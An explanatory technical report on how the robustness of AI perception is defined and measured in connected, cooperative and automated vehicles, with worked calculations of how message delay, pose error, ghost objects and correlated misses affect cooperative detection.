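# Robustness of AI in connected, cooperative and automated mobility, from single components to the whole system

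## Connected, cooperative and automated mobility and the role of AI in it

Connected, cooperative and automated mobility (CCAM) is road traffic in which automated vehicles exchange data with other vehicles, roadside equipment and control centres. Connection is the oldest of the three elements. The European Commission notes on its page *Cooperative, connected and automated mobility* that today's vehicles are already connected devices in many respects. Cooperation means that road users and traffic managers use the shared information to coordinate their actions, and automation means that software performs driving tasks. The Commission expects the three to merge over time.

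Much of that software is artificial intelligence (AI), mostly neural networks, which engineers train on recorded examples instead of writing out rules. A neural network that performs well on familiar data may fail in fog or when a lens is dirty. When vehicles share data by radio, one vehicle's error can also affect how another brakes. Robustness, the ability to keep performance at an acceptable level under specified disturbances, therefore concerns the whole system of connected vehicles as much as any single vehicle.

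Suppose a car approaches an intersection at 50 km/h, and a parked truck hides a pedestrian who is about to step into the road. A camera on a pole across the street has a clear view of her and sends its data to a roadside unit, which is fixed roadside equipment with a radio and often its own sensors. The car is the ego vehicle, the one whose perception and driving are being assessed. The roadside unit is its partner, and any other vehicle that sent the car data would be one too.

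*SECREDAS* (Van der Ploeg, van de Sluis and colleagues, 2023) describes a field demonstrator at an intersection in Helmond, the Netherlands. One camera system covered the whole intersection, an AI algorithm detected objects in its images, and a roadside unit sent their positions to the vehicles. A human driver remained responsible for safety in every test.

### From sensor to brake

An automated vehicle repeats the same chain of steps many times a second. It starts with sensing by cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points). Detection turns this raw data into a list of objects, each with a class, such as "pedestrian", and a box around it. Tracking links detections over time, so that a series of boxes becomes one person with a speed and a direction. Prediction estimates where that person will be over the next few seconds, planning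 sets the vehicle's path and speed, and control converts the plan into steering and braking.

At the intersection, the ego vehicle's own processing chain fails at the first step, sensing. The truck blocks both light and laser pulses, so the sensors do not record the person behind it and no detector can find that person. The roadside unit's message typically enters the chain later, around tracking, where the ego vehicle has to convert the reported position into its own coordinates and decide whether it belongs to an object it already tracks or to a new one.

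Developers train only some links in the chain from data. Detection nearly always uses a neural network. Tracking often still relies on explicit mathematics such as the Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against the position predicted by a motion model. Prediction can use either approach. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (Boban, Bazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes both a method that assumes constant acceleration and AI systems that use a car's position, heading and speed to predict whether it will leave a roundabout. Planning tends to combine trained networks with hand-written limits, while control mostly uses conventional engineering. Some manufacturers now train a single network to cover most of the chain, which makes the links harder to test individually. AI can also be used outside the vehicle. CCAM's *AIthena*, a European project page, lists traffic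 management as a use case alongside perception, situational awareness and decision.

Engineers build the whole chain for stated road, weather, speed and traffic conditions, which make up its operational design domain. A car built for dry city streets at up to 50 km/h should not drive in a snowstorm, even if nothing is wrong with it. Cooperation complicates the definition, because if the car needs the roadside unit to pass the truck safely at 50 km/h, the conditions must also include a working roadside unit.

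### What vehicles and roadside units send

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is the wireless exchange of messages between a vehicle and anything else. It includes vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) and vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) communication. In Europe, the standards body ETSI defines the messages.

The simplest message carries the sender's own state. ETSI's *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2026) specifies how vehicles and road infrastructure periodically broadcast their position, dynamics and attributes. This does not help the pedestrian, who has no radio. As Boban and colleagues point out, own-state messages work only if most or all vehicles send them.

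A second type of message closes that gap by listing the objects the sender has detected. The message in ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) covers road users without a radio, and the sender gives at least a detection time and a position for each object. The sender can also describe its sensors and the regions they actually cover. The receiver needs the description of the covered regions to tell whether an empty object list means that the road is clear or that the sender has no view of it.

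The sending rules determine how fresh the list is. *A Survey and Tutorial of Redundancy Mitigation for Vehicular Cooperative Perception* (Lyu, Noor-A-Rahim et al., 2025) describes them in detail. A station checks whether to send a message every 100 to 1000 milliseconds, and one message can hold up to 255 objects. The sender includes a newly detected pedestrian in its next message and must include her again once 500 milliseconds have passed. It can wait to report a detected car again until the car has moved 4 metres, changed its speed by 0.5 metres per second, turned by 4 degrees, or gone unreported for one second. In half a second, the ego vehicle covers about 7 metres and a walking pedestrian about 0.7.

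Several stations may report the same pedestrian. According to Lyu and colleagues, repeated reports can make the system more robust, but too many of them load the radio channel and delay other messages. ETSI therefore offers optional rules for leaving objects out. However, a filter that removes the second report of the pedestrian leaves the ego vehicle with nothing to check the first against.

A third type of message, still under development, carries intentions such as a planned trajectory, so that vehicles can negotiate who goes first. In research systems, partners also exchange neural features, the intermediate arrays of numbers that a network computes as it turns raw data into detections.

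Data also flows to and from control centres, which can collect reports from the road and return warnings. A remote driver can also take over, in which case the car transmits video and receives steering and braking commands. Boban and colleagues cite a test of remote driving with a real vehicle over a 5G network. It was safe only at low speeds because of the long delay before the scene in front of the car's camera appeared on the operator's screen.

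### Three places to combine the data

Cooperative perception means detecting road users by combining the ego vehicle's sensor data with data from partners. Designs differ in the stage at which they combine the data. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each scheme as a sequence of operations. An encoder turns raw data into features, a decoder turns features into bounding boxes, and fusion takes place before, between or after these two steps.

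| Scheme | What the partner sends | Order of operations | Load on the radio channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Raw sensor data | fuse → encode → decode | Highest |
| Intermediate fusion | Neural features | encode → fuse → decode | In between, depending on compression |
| Late fusion | Finished detections | encode → decode → fuse | Lowest |

Suppose, for illustration, that a lidar sweep has 100,000 points, each with four values of four bytes. Each sweep is then 1.6 megabytes, and sending ten a second takes 128 megabits per second. A bounding box for a detected object needs only seven values: three for position, three for size and one for heading. Sending fifty boxes ten times a second takes about 0.11 megabits per second, less than a thousandth as much. A feature grid of 100 by 100 cells with 64 values each holds 640,000 numbers, more than the raw sweep, so intermediate fusion saves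 bandwidth only if the sender compresses the features or sends only some of them.

Boban and colleagues consider sending raw sensor data practically infeasible within the bandwidth of V2X networks, and current V2X standards follow the late fusion scheme. Late fusion also lets a roadside camera and a car with lidar work together without matching networks, whereas features from one network may be useless to another. However, it discards context. If the roadside detector gives a half-visible pedestrian a low score and drops her from its list, the ego vehicle receives no data about her to re-evaluate. Late fusion is also highly sensitive to pose error, an error in a vehicle's estimate of its own position and heading. Hybrid designs use bandwidth selectively, sending features where two fields of view overlap and finished detections elsewhere.

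### Where a fault can sit

One can judge robustness at three levels: the component (a single AI module), the vehicle (one complete automated vehicle), and the cooperative system (all vehicles, roadside units, networks and control centres acting together). A fault at any of these levels could harm the pedestrian behind the truck.

At component level, the roadside detector might miss the pedestrian because she wears a dark coat at dusk. This matters if the detector misses her in every image until she reaches the kerb, but a miss in a single image need not matter, since a tracker can usually bridge a short gap in detections.

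A vehicle-level failure can happen even when every detector works as intended. For example, a correct message may arrive in time, but the ego vehicle's tracker discards it as noise because none of the vehicle's own sensors confirm it. Alternatively, the tracker may accept the message, but the planner brakes too late.

Other faults appear only between the participants. The roadside unit's clock may run half a second slow. A two-metre error in the car's pose is harmless while the car follows its own lane markings, but it may make a pedestrian in the road appear to be on the pavement when the car converts her position into its own coordinates. A crowded channel may add latency, the delay between a partner sensing something and the ego vehicle using that information. If the roadside unit reports a pedestrian who does not exist, every car that relies on the unit may brake at once. This would be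 a common-cause failure, in which several units fail together for the same reason.

Cooperation can thus introduce errors as well as fail to correct them. Guo and colleagues distinguish misleading errors, where the ego vehicle alone would have been right but the combined result is wrong, from miscorrected errors, where the ego vehicle alone was wrong and the partner's data did not correct it. Either type can be a missed object, a misplaced object or a detection of an object that does not exist.

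### How researchers score detections

Researchers usually measure how well a predicted box matches the true one by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, typically as seen from above. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the pedestrian's true box is 0.6 by 0.6 metres and the predicted box is the same size but 0.3 metres to one side, the shared area is 0.18 square metres and the total area is 0.54, so the IoU is 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, she counts as not correctly detected. The same shift along the length of the parked truck, which measures 8 by 2.5 metres, gives an IoU of 0.93. A fixed threshold therefore allows much smaller position errors for people than for trucks.

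Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance over a whole dataset. To calculate it, one sorts the predicted boxes by the detector's confidence and records the precision at each correct box, meaning the share of boxes up to that point that are correct. AP is the average of these values over all real objects, with zero for each object missed. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision values before averaging. For example, a detector might predict five boxes for four pedestrians, which are, in order of confidence, correct, correct, false, correct and false. The precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75, and the missed pedestrian adds 0. The average is 0.69, or an AP of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100.

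The score would be the same whether the missed pedestrian was far off on the pavement or right behind the truck, so two kinds of test are needed. A dataset test scores outputs on stored data. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, usually in a simulator, so its outputs change what it meets next and testers can count collisions.

### What is on the road in 2026

Boban and colleagues place the state of the art in automated driving mainly at Level 2, where the driver supervises constantly, and Level 3, where the system drives under limited conditions and can ask the driver to take over. Supervised systems are spreading in Europe. Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, reports that the Dutch authority RDW has granted provisional EU type-approval to FSD (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system, and that Lithuania and Estonia have authorised it nationally. Driverless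 taxis carry passengers in some American and Chinese cities.

Cooperative mobility lags behind. Messages in which vehicles describe their own state are in regular use, and Bauder (2023), in *Cooperative Awareness Messages*, reports that Volkswagen's cooperative vehicles in Europe send them. However, Boban and colleagues find no massive-scale V2X deployment anywhere. Regulation has not sped up deployment either. The European Commission adopted rules for cooperative services in March 2019, but they never entered into force because the Council of the European Union objected.

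A European standard exists for object lists, and their use has been demonstrated in the field, for example in Helmond. In the United States, the engineering association SAE issued *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025), an information report on who might take part and what data they could share. Intermediate fusion and negotiated manoeuvres exist mainly in research, so most of the evidence on how disturbances affect them comes from calculations, stored data and simulators.

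## How robustness is defined and measured

Researchers use the word "robustness" for several different properties, so results from calculations, stored data and simulators are comparable only if they measure the same one. A detector can count as robust under one definition and fail under another, even though its outputs are the same.

### Competing definitions

The broadest definition of robustness comes from *DIS 24029-3* (ISO/IEC, 2025), a draft standard by the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC. It builds on the committee's general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". On a literal reading, every loss of accuracy is a failure, whatever the cause.

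The committee then distinguishes between in-domain and out-of-domain robustness. In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult conditions within the intended use, such as noise from a poor sensor. Out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs from outside the intended use, or familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. For example, a detector developed in a city full of cars may lose accuracy in a city full of bicycles, even if every bicycle there resembles one in the training data.

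*Letter from the Guest Editors* (van Schijndel, Sciarretta and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a journal issue on the safety of AI in automated vehicles, defines robustness more narrowly. It uses the term for how the AI responds to a situation it has not yet experienced, outside both its training set and its operational design domain. Whether the AI does what its designers intended inside that domain is treated as a separate matter. The definition does not require the system to maintain its performance, so a car that stops driving and pulls over in a snowstorm may still have responded well.

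Older definitions from systems engineering differ on whether a robust system may operate at reduced performance. One definition in SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in a systems-engineering reference work, requires a system to withstand external demands "without degradation or loss of functionality". ATIS's *system robustness*, an entry in a telecommunications glossary, defines a system as robust to the extent that it continues to function despite faults in its parts, even if it performs less well until someone repairs them.

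Applied to the same three events, the definitions lead to different verdicts:

| Definition | The detector misses more pedestrians in light fog, for which the car is designed | The car stops in a snowstorm, for which it is not designed | The car loses a camera and continues at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, read literally | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Van Schijndel and colleagues | A question of intended behaviour | Possibly a good response | Depends on whether the loss of a camera is a new situation for the AI |
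| ATIS | Not covered, since no part is faulty | Not covered | Robust |

Reliability is the broader property of working correctly over time, both in ordinary use and under disturbance, and the ISO/IEC quality model for AI lists robustness as one part of it. A draft by ISO/IEC (2024) defines resilience as the ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity. Resilience allows the requirement to change while the adversity lasts. Security is protection against deliberate interference, including harm that does not affect driving, such as the theft of a car's location history.

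### Naming the disturbance and the acceptable loss

No one can test performance under "any circumstances", because a test covers only a finite number of conditions. Some conditions also defeat every system. Paint over the lens blinds any camera, so every camera-based detector fails the requirement if it is taken literally. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, call measuring the overall robustness of an AI system generally impractical, but consider it feasible once developers define robustness as resistance to specific conditions. The relevant conditions depend on the use. Fog and heavy rain, for example, affect a driverless train, but usually not a vehicle that stays inside a factory.

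The acceptable loss needs a numerical limit too, because almost any detector loses a little accuracy in light rain and would fail a rule that allowed no loss. For tests that measure a drop in performance, ISO/IEC requires developers to justify the threshold and to set it before the assessment, which keeps them from choosing one that the results happen to meet. A system counts as robust in that respect if the measured drop stays below the threshold. A complete claim might read: "In fog that reduces visibility to 100 metres, AP for pedestrians at an IoU threshold of 0.5 is at most 5 points lower than in clear weather."

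Even a careful list of disturbances leaves gaps, because disturbances can combine. With 14 kinds of disturbance at five strengths each, there are 70 single conditions but 2,275 pairs of two different kinds. The draft requires tests of "meaningful combinations" and lets the tester choose them. A claim of robustness therefore holds only for the listed conditions, and readers need to see the list.

ISO/IEC also accepts that a system can be robust through organizational measures, such as detecting a disturbance and handing control to an operator. The test is then whether the system recognizes the disturbance. A car whose pedestrian detector is useless in fog can therefore still be robust to fog if it detects the fog early enough for a driver to take over or for the car to enter a fallback, a reduced mode for when it can no longer rely on an input or component. A car with the same detector would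 have no robust response if it had no driver on board and no safe place to stop.

### Measures for a single component

After naming the disturbances, developers must decide how to combine many test results into one number. Chen and Das (2023), in *AI Maintenance*, distinguish evaluation in the average case, in the worst case, and on new data that differ from the training data. The formulas below use f for the detector, x for an input such as an image, y for the correct answer, and a loss that grows with the detector's error.

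The worst-case measure allows any change δ to the input up to a size ε and counts the most harmful one:

worst-case loss = average over all inputs x of [ the maximum of loss(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

In one common version of the worst-case measure, if pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 4, every pixel can change by up to 4 levels. If even one out of a million such changes to an image makes the detector miss the pedestrian, the measure counts a miss for that image. This strictness is appropriate when the threat is an attacker, who would look for exactly that change.

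The maximum is hard to calculate because nobody can try every change. A search that finds a harmful change shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. Formal methods can prove that no harmful change exists within the bound, but they cannot check every property. Statistical sampling cannot provide such a proof, but ISO/IEC notes that it can explore more of the input space and produce counterexamples. Any result also applies only within the bound. Heavy fog changes many pixels by far more than 4 levels, so a detector with a perfect result at that bound may still fail in fog.

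For fog, darkness and similar conditions, researchers usually apply a fixed set of K corruptions, which are natural or technical degradations of sensor data, and average the results:

average loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K) / K

Here L₁ is the loss on the whole dataset under the first corruption, and so on. The formula gives each corruption equal weight, however often it occurs on the road.

Relative corruption error expresses the loss as a share of the detector's performance on clean data:

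relative corruption error = (clean AP − corrupted AP) / clean AP

The mean of this value over all corruptions is a common headline figure, but it can mislead. *RCP-Bench* (Du, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested cooperative detectors with 14 types of camera corruption. The table shows results from its supplement at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with the ego vehicle and its partners under the same corruption. V2X-ViT and AttFuse are networks that fuse neural features from several vehicles. The last column is the clean AP multiplied by the share that remains.

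| Detector | Clean AP | Mean relative corruption error | Average AP under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2X-ViT | 58.6 | 62.1% | 22.2 |
| AttFuse | 37.1 | 57.0% | 16.0 |
| Single vehicle | 35.7 | 65.1% | 12.4 |

Relative error is informative only alongside the clean AP or the AP that remains under corruption. V2X-ViT and the single-vehicle detector lose nearly the same share of their AP, but V2X-ViT keeps almost twice as much. AttFuse has the lowest relative error of the three, yet V2X-ViT still detects more under corruption because its clean AP is much higher. Even a detector that finds almost nothing in clear weather can achieve an excellent relative score, because it has little AP to lose.

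The choice of corruptions also affects the mean. One of the 14 is a time shift between the vehicles' images, which cannot affect a vehicle driving alone, so the single vehicle gets a zero for it. Without that corruption, the means are 65.5% for V2X-ViT and 70.1% for the single vehicle, and the gap grows from 3 points to almost 5. Three other corruptions are types of image noise, and counting them as one would lower V2X-ViT's mean from 62.1% to 58.1%.

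The same abbreviation can stand for different calculations. *Diff-KD* (2026) calculates mRCE by averaging the relative losses at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, whereas the supplement to *RCP-Bench* reports a separate value for each threshold. V2X-ViT's mRCE is 62.1% at 0.5 and 66.2% at 0.7 when reported separately, but would be 64.1% when averaged.

Some tests measure only whether the output stays the same when the input changes, which ISO/IEC calls stability. These tests cost less because nobody has to label the correct answers. However, they do not check whether the output is correct, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in both clear weather and fog counts as stable.

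### Never worse than driving alone

Cooperation adds a requirement that a single vehicle does not have. If a partner's data are poor, the ego vehicle could in principle ignore them and rely on its own sensors, so cooperation should never leave it worse off than driving alone:

AP with disturbed partners ≥ AP of the ego vehicle alone

Existing systems can violate this condition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators*, degraded the partners' cameras in a simulated dataset but left the ego vehicle's cameras clean. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the detector reached an AP of 56.81 with clean partners and 38.31 when it discarded their data. AP was 37.25 with the partners in heavy fog and 36.48 with strong motion blur, so in both cases the detector would have done better without the partners' data.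 In the other six test conditions, cooperation still raised AP by 0.54 to 14.69 points.

Finding this crossing point requires the result for driving alone as well as the relative error. In this experiment, cooperation becomes worse than driving alone once the detector loses more than 1 − 38.31/56.81, or 32.6%, of its clean AP. Heavy fog reduced its AP by 34.4%. If the clean cooperative AP had been only 42, a loss of 9% would have been enough. A system that gains little from cooperation can therefore lose little AP before a poor partner makes it perform worse than it would alone.

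Du and colleagues report a score for such harm, which they call NegC. Its published values fit the following formula, multiplied by 100:

(100 − AP with degraded partners) / (100 − AP alone)

A score above 100 means that cooperating with the degraded partners gives worse results than the vehicle achieves alone. When only the partners' cameras are dark, V2X-ViT's AP falls to 32.95, below the single vehicle's 35.68, which gives a score of about 104.

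Comparisons between a cooperative system and a vehicle operating alone depend heavily on how "alone" is defined. Wang and colleagues used the cooperative network and discarded the partners' data. A network built for a single vehicle may perform better than a cooperative one without partners, in which case the cooperative system has to beat a stronger baseline. Both systems must also face the same disturbance. If fog covers the whole intersection, the fair comparison is with a lone vehicle in the same fog.

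A system may also ignore a bad partner too late, after the partner's data has already affected how it processes the ego vehicle's images. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale internal values using a mean and a variance stored during training. A common way to adapt a network to new conditions is to recalculate both from the current images. If the software calculates them over all vehicles together, fog in the partner's images also shifts the values for the ego vehicle's clean images. With one partner and equal shares of the data, the shift is half the difference between the two vehicles' means, divided by the pooled standard deviation. Wang and colleagues found that this effect lowered AP for detection from the ego vehicle's own features from 38.31 to between 31.63 and 34.73, although nothing was wrong with its cameras. A system meets the criterion reliably only if it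 keeps an unaltered path from the ego vehicle's own sensors to its detections.

AP is also too coarse to show that cooperation never makes detection worse. Suppose the ego vehicle alone detects 600 of 1,000 road users, and cooperation adds 150 others but loses 20 of the original 600. AP will probably rise, even though the vehicle now misses 20 road users it would have detected alone. These are the misleading errors that Guo and colleagues describe. A strict test would check for them object by object and count a lost pedestrian 10 metres ahead as a violation even if AP had improved.

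Experiments increasingly include comparisons with a lone vehicle. *CoAnchor* (2026) uses them to show how much of the gain from cooperation remains under heavy disturbance.

### Measures for the vehicle and the cooperative system

For a complete vehicle, the most direct measure of robustness is the rate of collisions or traffic-rule violations under a stated disturbance, per kilometre or per test run. The vehicle's progress should be reported alongside this rate, because a vehicle can avoid collisions by not moving. Estimating the rate also takes many runs. If a vehicle completes 300 independent runs without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate is still about one in 100 runs.

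The comparison with driving alone also applies at this level. *SafeCoop* (2025) compares driving performance under four conditions: normal cooperation, no cooperation, manipulated messages, and manipulated messages with a defence. The no-cooperation condition is essential because, without it, a defence that recovers half of the lost performance would look successful even if the car still drove worse than it would alone.

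A cooperative system also needs a measure of how far one fault reaches, such as the number of vehicles that change their behaviour because of it within a set time. Adding up each vehicle's probability of reacting gives an estimate of this number in advance. If a roadside unit reports a pedestrian who does not exist, and each of 12 approaching cars has a 90% chance of braking, the expected reach is 10.8 vehicles. If the false detection comes from one car's own camera, that car brakes, and three neighbours that receive its message might each have a 20% chance of following, which gives an expected reach of 1.6. The collision rate of an individual car does not capture this difference, because the average is the same whether 12 cars fail on 12 different days or fail together at one intersection, where they also block each other's escape routes.

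Time to recover runs from the moment performance drops below the acceptable level until it returns to that level and stays there. Testers have to state whether they start timing when the disturbance begins or when it ends. Timing from the beginning includes how long the system takes to notice the fault and enter a fallback, while timing from the end shows after-effects, such as a false object that remains in the tracker after the false messages have stopped. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 14 metres during each second of recovery.

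### Why a component score does not determine these outcomes

A detector's AP is one input to all these measures, but it leaves out much of what determines them, including where the errors are, as with the pedestrian behind the truck. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) reports that, on a simulated dataset, most of the wrong boxes from a single vehicle's detector were more than 50 metres away. An attacker would instead choose nearby objects that affect the next decision.

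AP also does not reflect the order of errors in time. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* cites an analysis of a tracker that runs at 30 images a second and deletes an established object through timeout only after 60 consecutive missed detections, or two seconds. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 100 of 1,000 images. If the misses are scattered, the tracker keeps her track and the car can still brake for her. If they are consecutive, the tracker deletes her after the first 60, and the car has no record of her for the remaining 40 images. The miss rate is 10% in both cases. Under the same rule, a false object that has become an established track could remain for two seconds after the last false detection, while the car travels 28 metres.

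The vehicle's response matters as well. Even with a poor detector, a planner can prevent a collision by slowing down when detections become uncertain. A planner that brakes sharply for every weak detection can cause a rear-end collision, even if the detector is good. Each response also changes the images the vehicle receives next, and tests on stored data cannot reproduce that change. The ISO/IEC draft treats this as a separate property called reachability, which is whether a system controlled by the network can end up in a given set of states, such as a collision, over a sequence of steps. According to the draft, statistical tests can miss some of the sequences that lead to those states, and the probability of the missed sequences is hard to estimate.

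Schnitzer and colleagues warn for similar reasons that fixed thresholds for component metrics can create false confidence in the safety of the whole system. They recommend that safety engineers, AI specialists and experts in the application jointly judge the component evidence and document why it is adequate. For a cooperative system, that judgement has to take into account how many vehicles rely on the component.

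## What calculation shows about errors in shared perception

Even if a roadside unit locates a car perfectly, the detection can lose accuracy because the ego vehicle receives the box late and places it using an imperfect estimate of its own pose. Simple geometry shows how large these errors must be before the box no longer counts as correct.

### Late messages

Suppose a car of length L and width W moves forward by a distance d between the partner's measurement and the moment the ego vehicle uses it. The old box and the true box share an area of (L − d) × W and together cover (L + d) × W. The width cancels out:

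IoU = (L − d) / (L + d)

A 4.5-metre car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 1.5 metres in 100 milliseconds, which reduces the IoU to 3/6, or 0.5. Rearranging the formula gives the displacement at which the IoU falls to a threshold τ:

d = L × (1 − τ) / (1 + τ)

For a threshold of 0.7, the limit is 0.79 metres, which the car covers in 53 milliseconds. The same calculation for other road users, with typical sizes and speeds, gives these limits:

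| Road user | Length | Speed | Delay at which IoU falls to 0.5 | Delay at which IoU falls to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.6 m | 1.4 m/s | 143 ms | 76 ms |
| Cyclist | 1.8 m | 5 m/s | 120 ms | 64 ms |
| Car | 4.5 m | 15 m/s | 100 ms | 53 ms |
| Truck | 8 m | 15 m/s | 178 ms | 94 ms |

Pedestrians move slowly, but their boxes are so small that only slightly more delay is acceptable than for a car. A box beyond the limit lowers AP in two ways, because the real object counts as missed and the old box counts as a false alarm.

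Radio transmission is only part of the delay. A partner that sends every 100 milliseconds can hold a finished detection for nearly that long before sending it. Under the ETSI sending rules, it can also leave a car out of its messages until the car has moved 4 metres. At 15 m/s that takes 267 milliseconds, and the last box it sent would then have an IoU of 0.06 with the car's current position, so receivers have to correct for motion.

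### Motion compensation

The simplest correction moves each object along its reported velocity for as long as the data are old. *FFBL-Coop* (2026) applies it to detections that a drone sends to a vehicle:

corrected position = reported position + velocity × (time of use − time of measurement)

For a car driving straight at constant speed, this correction removes the whole displacement if the reported velocity and both clocks are right. If the roadside unit's clock runs half a second slow, a fresh message looks half a second old. The correction then places the box 7.5 metres ahead of the car's true position, although the uncorrected box would have been nearly right.

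If the car brakes, compensation leaves an error of ½at², where a is the deceleration and t the age of the data. At 8 m/s², which is hard braking, the error is 0.16 metres after 200 milliseconds and 1 metre after 500. The IoU of the 4.5-metre car falls to 0.7 after about 450 milliseconds, compared with 53 without compensation, so compensation helps a great deal even when its assumption is wrong. However, the remaining error is in the dangerous direction if the braking car is directly ahead, because the ego vehicle overestimates the distance to it.

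Turning is harder to correct because the error runs across the narrow side of the box. A car driving at 7 m/s around a curve with a radius of 12 metres ends up about 0.5 metres to the side of its straight-line prediction after 500 milliseconds. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, this sideways error alone reduces the IoU to 0.56, and the predicted box's heading is also off by 17°. Pedestrians can change their motion even faster. If the woman behind the truck was standing still when the camera detected her, her reported velocity is zero, so the correction has no effect.

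Learned methods are designed to predict such movements from earlier data. In *CoopTrack* (2025), one such method reduced the loss in detection score caused by a 500-millisecond delay from 15.3% to 3.8%. These methods can still fail on particular movements. *DATA* (2025) shows an intersection where latency displaces bounding boxes by up to a car's length. An existing learned method corrected the boxes for traffic in one direction but not for the crossing traffic.

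It is less clear how often real traffic breaks the constant-velocity assumption. In a real V2V dataset, *CoAnchor* found that 19% of test frames contained an object that turned by more than 15° between frames or lay more than 0.5 metres from its constant-velocity prediction. But at ten frames a second, a deviation of 0.5 metres implies an acceleration of about 50 m/s². No ordinary car can reach that, so many of these frames may reflect annotation jitter.

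### Errors in heading and position

A heading error shifts received objects sideways, and the shift grows with distance. If the ego vehicle's heading estimate is wrong by an angle θ, an object at distance r appears about r × tan θ to the side. For 1° and 50 metres, that is 0.87 metres. If the object is an oncoming car, the shift runs across its 1.8-metre width:

IoU = (1.8 − 0.87) / (1.8 + 0.87) ≈ 0.35

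If the car is crossing instead, the shift runs along its length and the IoU is 0.68. The same error therefore takes the IoU below a threshold of 0.5 for an oncoming car but not for a crossing one. With a 1° error, the IoU of an oncoming car falls to 0.5 at 34 metres, and that of a pedestrian at 11 metres. Over longer ranges, even good heading estimates are not enough. *MMUSV-Sim* (2026), a simulator for cooperating boats, gives a shift of 4.2 metres for a heading error of 1.2° at 200 metres.

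When the partner is also a vehicle, its pose error adds to the ego vehicle's. *SparseAlign* (2025) notes that errors in the two vehicles' headings amplify the relative position error. Even without heading errors, two independent position errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre each produce a relative position error with a standard deviation of 1.4 metres.

A roadside unit does not move, but a fault in its calibration can displace everything it reports. Sun, Huang and Cao (2026), in *CoMET*, analysed recordings from real roadside units and vehicles and found that most of the misplacement was a slowly drifting offset common to all objects in a message:

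received position = true position − shared offset + individual error

In the tests, this misplacement reduced AP more than latency did. It is also hard to notice, because ten cars that are all 1 metre too far left still form a plausible street scene. The ego vehicle can measure the offset only by comparing objects that both it and the roadside unit detect. It can then apply the same correction to the hidden pedestrian.

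However, 38% of the messages contained no shared object. Sun and colleagues therefore track the offset with a Kalman filter, which carries the last estimate forward and increases its uncertainty until another shared object appears. The remaining error was about 0.41 metres, measured against a smoothed reference. If this error were entirely sideways, the box for a 1.8-metre-wide car would have an IoU of 0.63, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.7.

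The same pattern appears in published scores. *CoST* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that late fusion on a real roadside dataset reached an AP of 56.8 at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 54.0 without cooperation. At a threshold of 0.7, late fusion reached 40.3, compared with 46.6 without cooperation. Slightly displaced boxes would produce this reversal, but the scores alone cannot prove that displacement caused it.

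### From a displaced box to a ghost vehicle

Before combining two reports, the ego vehicle has to decide whether they describe the same object. Suppose two partners report one car, and each partner's satellite position has a standard deviation of 2 metres in each direction, so the difference between their reports has a standard deviation of 2.8 metres. If the software matches only reports that are less than 5 metres apart, it fails to match these two about 21% of the time and records a second car that does not exist. A wider limit would prevent some of these errors, but a car in the next lane may be only 3.5 metres away, and the software could merge it with the first.

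Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, simulated this process on a motorway where half the vehicles were connected. Within 50 metres, the ego vehicle's own sensors located about 71% of the surrounding vehicles, and error-free cooperation raised this to 98%. Satellite-positioning errors of 2 metres reduced the share by about 3%, but also created roughly one ghost in each 50-metre band of distance. The share of real vehicles located does not count ghosts, so it understates the effect of the positioning errors. In Guo and colleagues' terms, a ghost is a misleading error if the ego vehicle alone would have reported just one car.

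With high sensing noise, the number of ghosts rose to about four per band, but that noise was extreme, with a standard deviation of about 5 metres in position measurements at 100 metres. Mohammadisarab and colleagues also fused each set of reports without using earlier results. A tracker that requires several consistent detections would remove many short-lived ghosts. It would be less effective against a slowly drifting offset like the one Sun and colleagues found, which could keep a ghost in nearly the same place for seconds.

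### When two observers miss the same object

Additional observers can compensate for misses and lost messages. If two partners can both see the pedestrian, and each misses her with probability p = 0.05, both miss her with probability p² = 0.0025, provided that their misses are independent. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability becomes:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With ρ = 0.3, the probability that both observers miss her is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.01675, nearly seven times as high as with independent errors. Once the first observer has missed her, the second has a 33.5% probability of missing her, instead of 5%.

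The correlation between observers' errors matters more as detectors improve. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, show that if each observer misses an object with small probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss it is approximately ρp + p². As p falls, the first term soon becomes much larger than the second. If each observer misses one object in 1,000 and the correlation is still 0.3, both miss about 300 objects in a million, compared with one in a million if their errors were independent.

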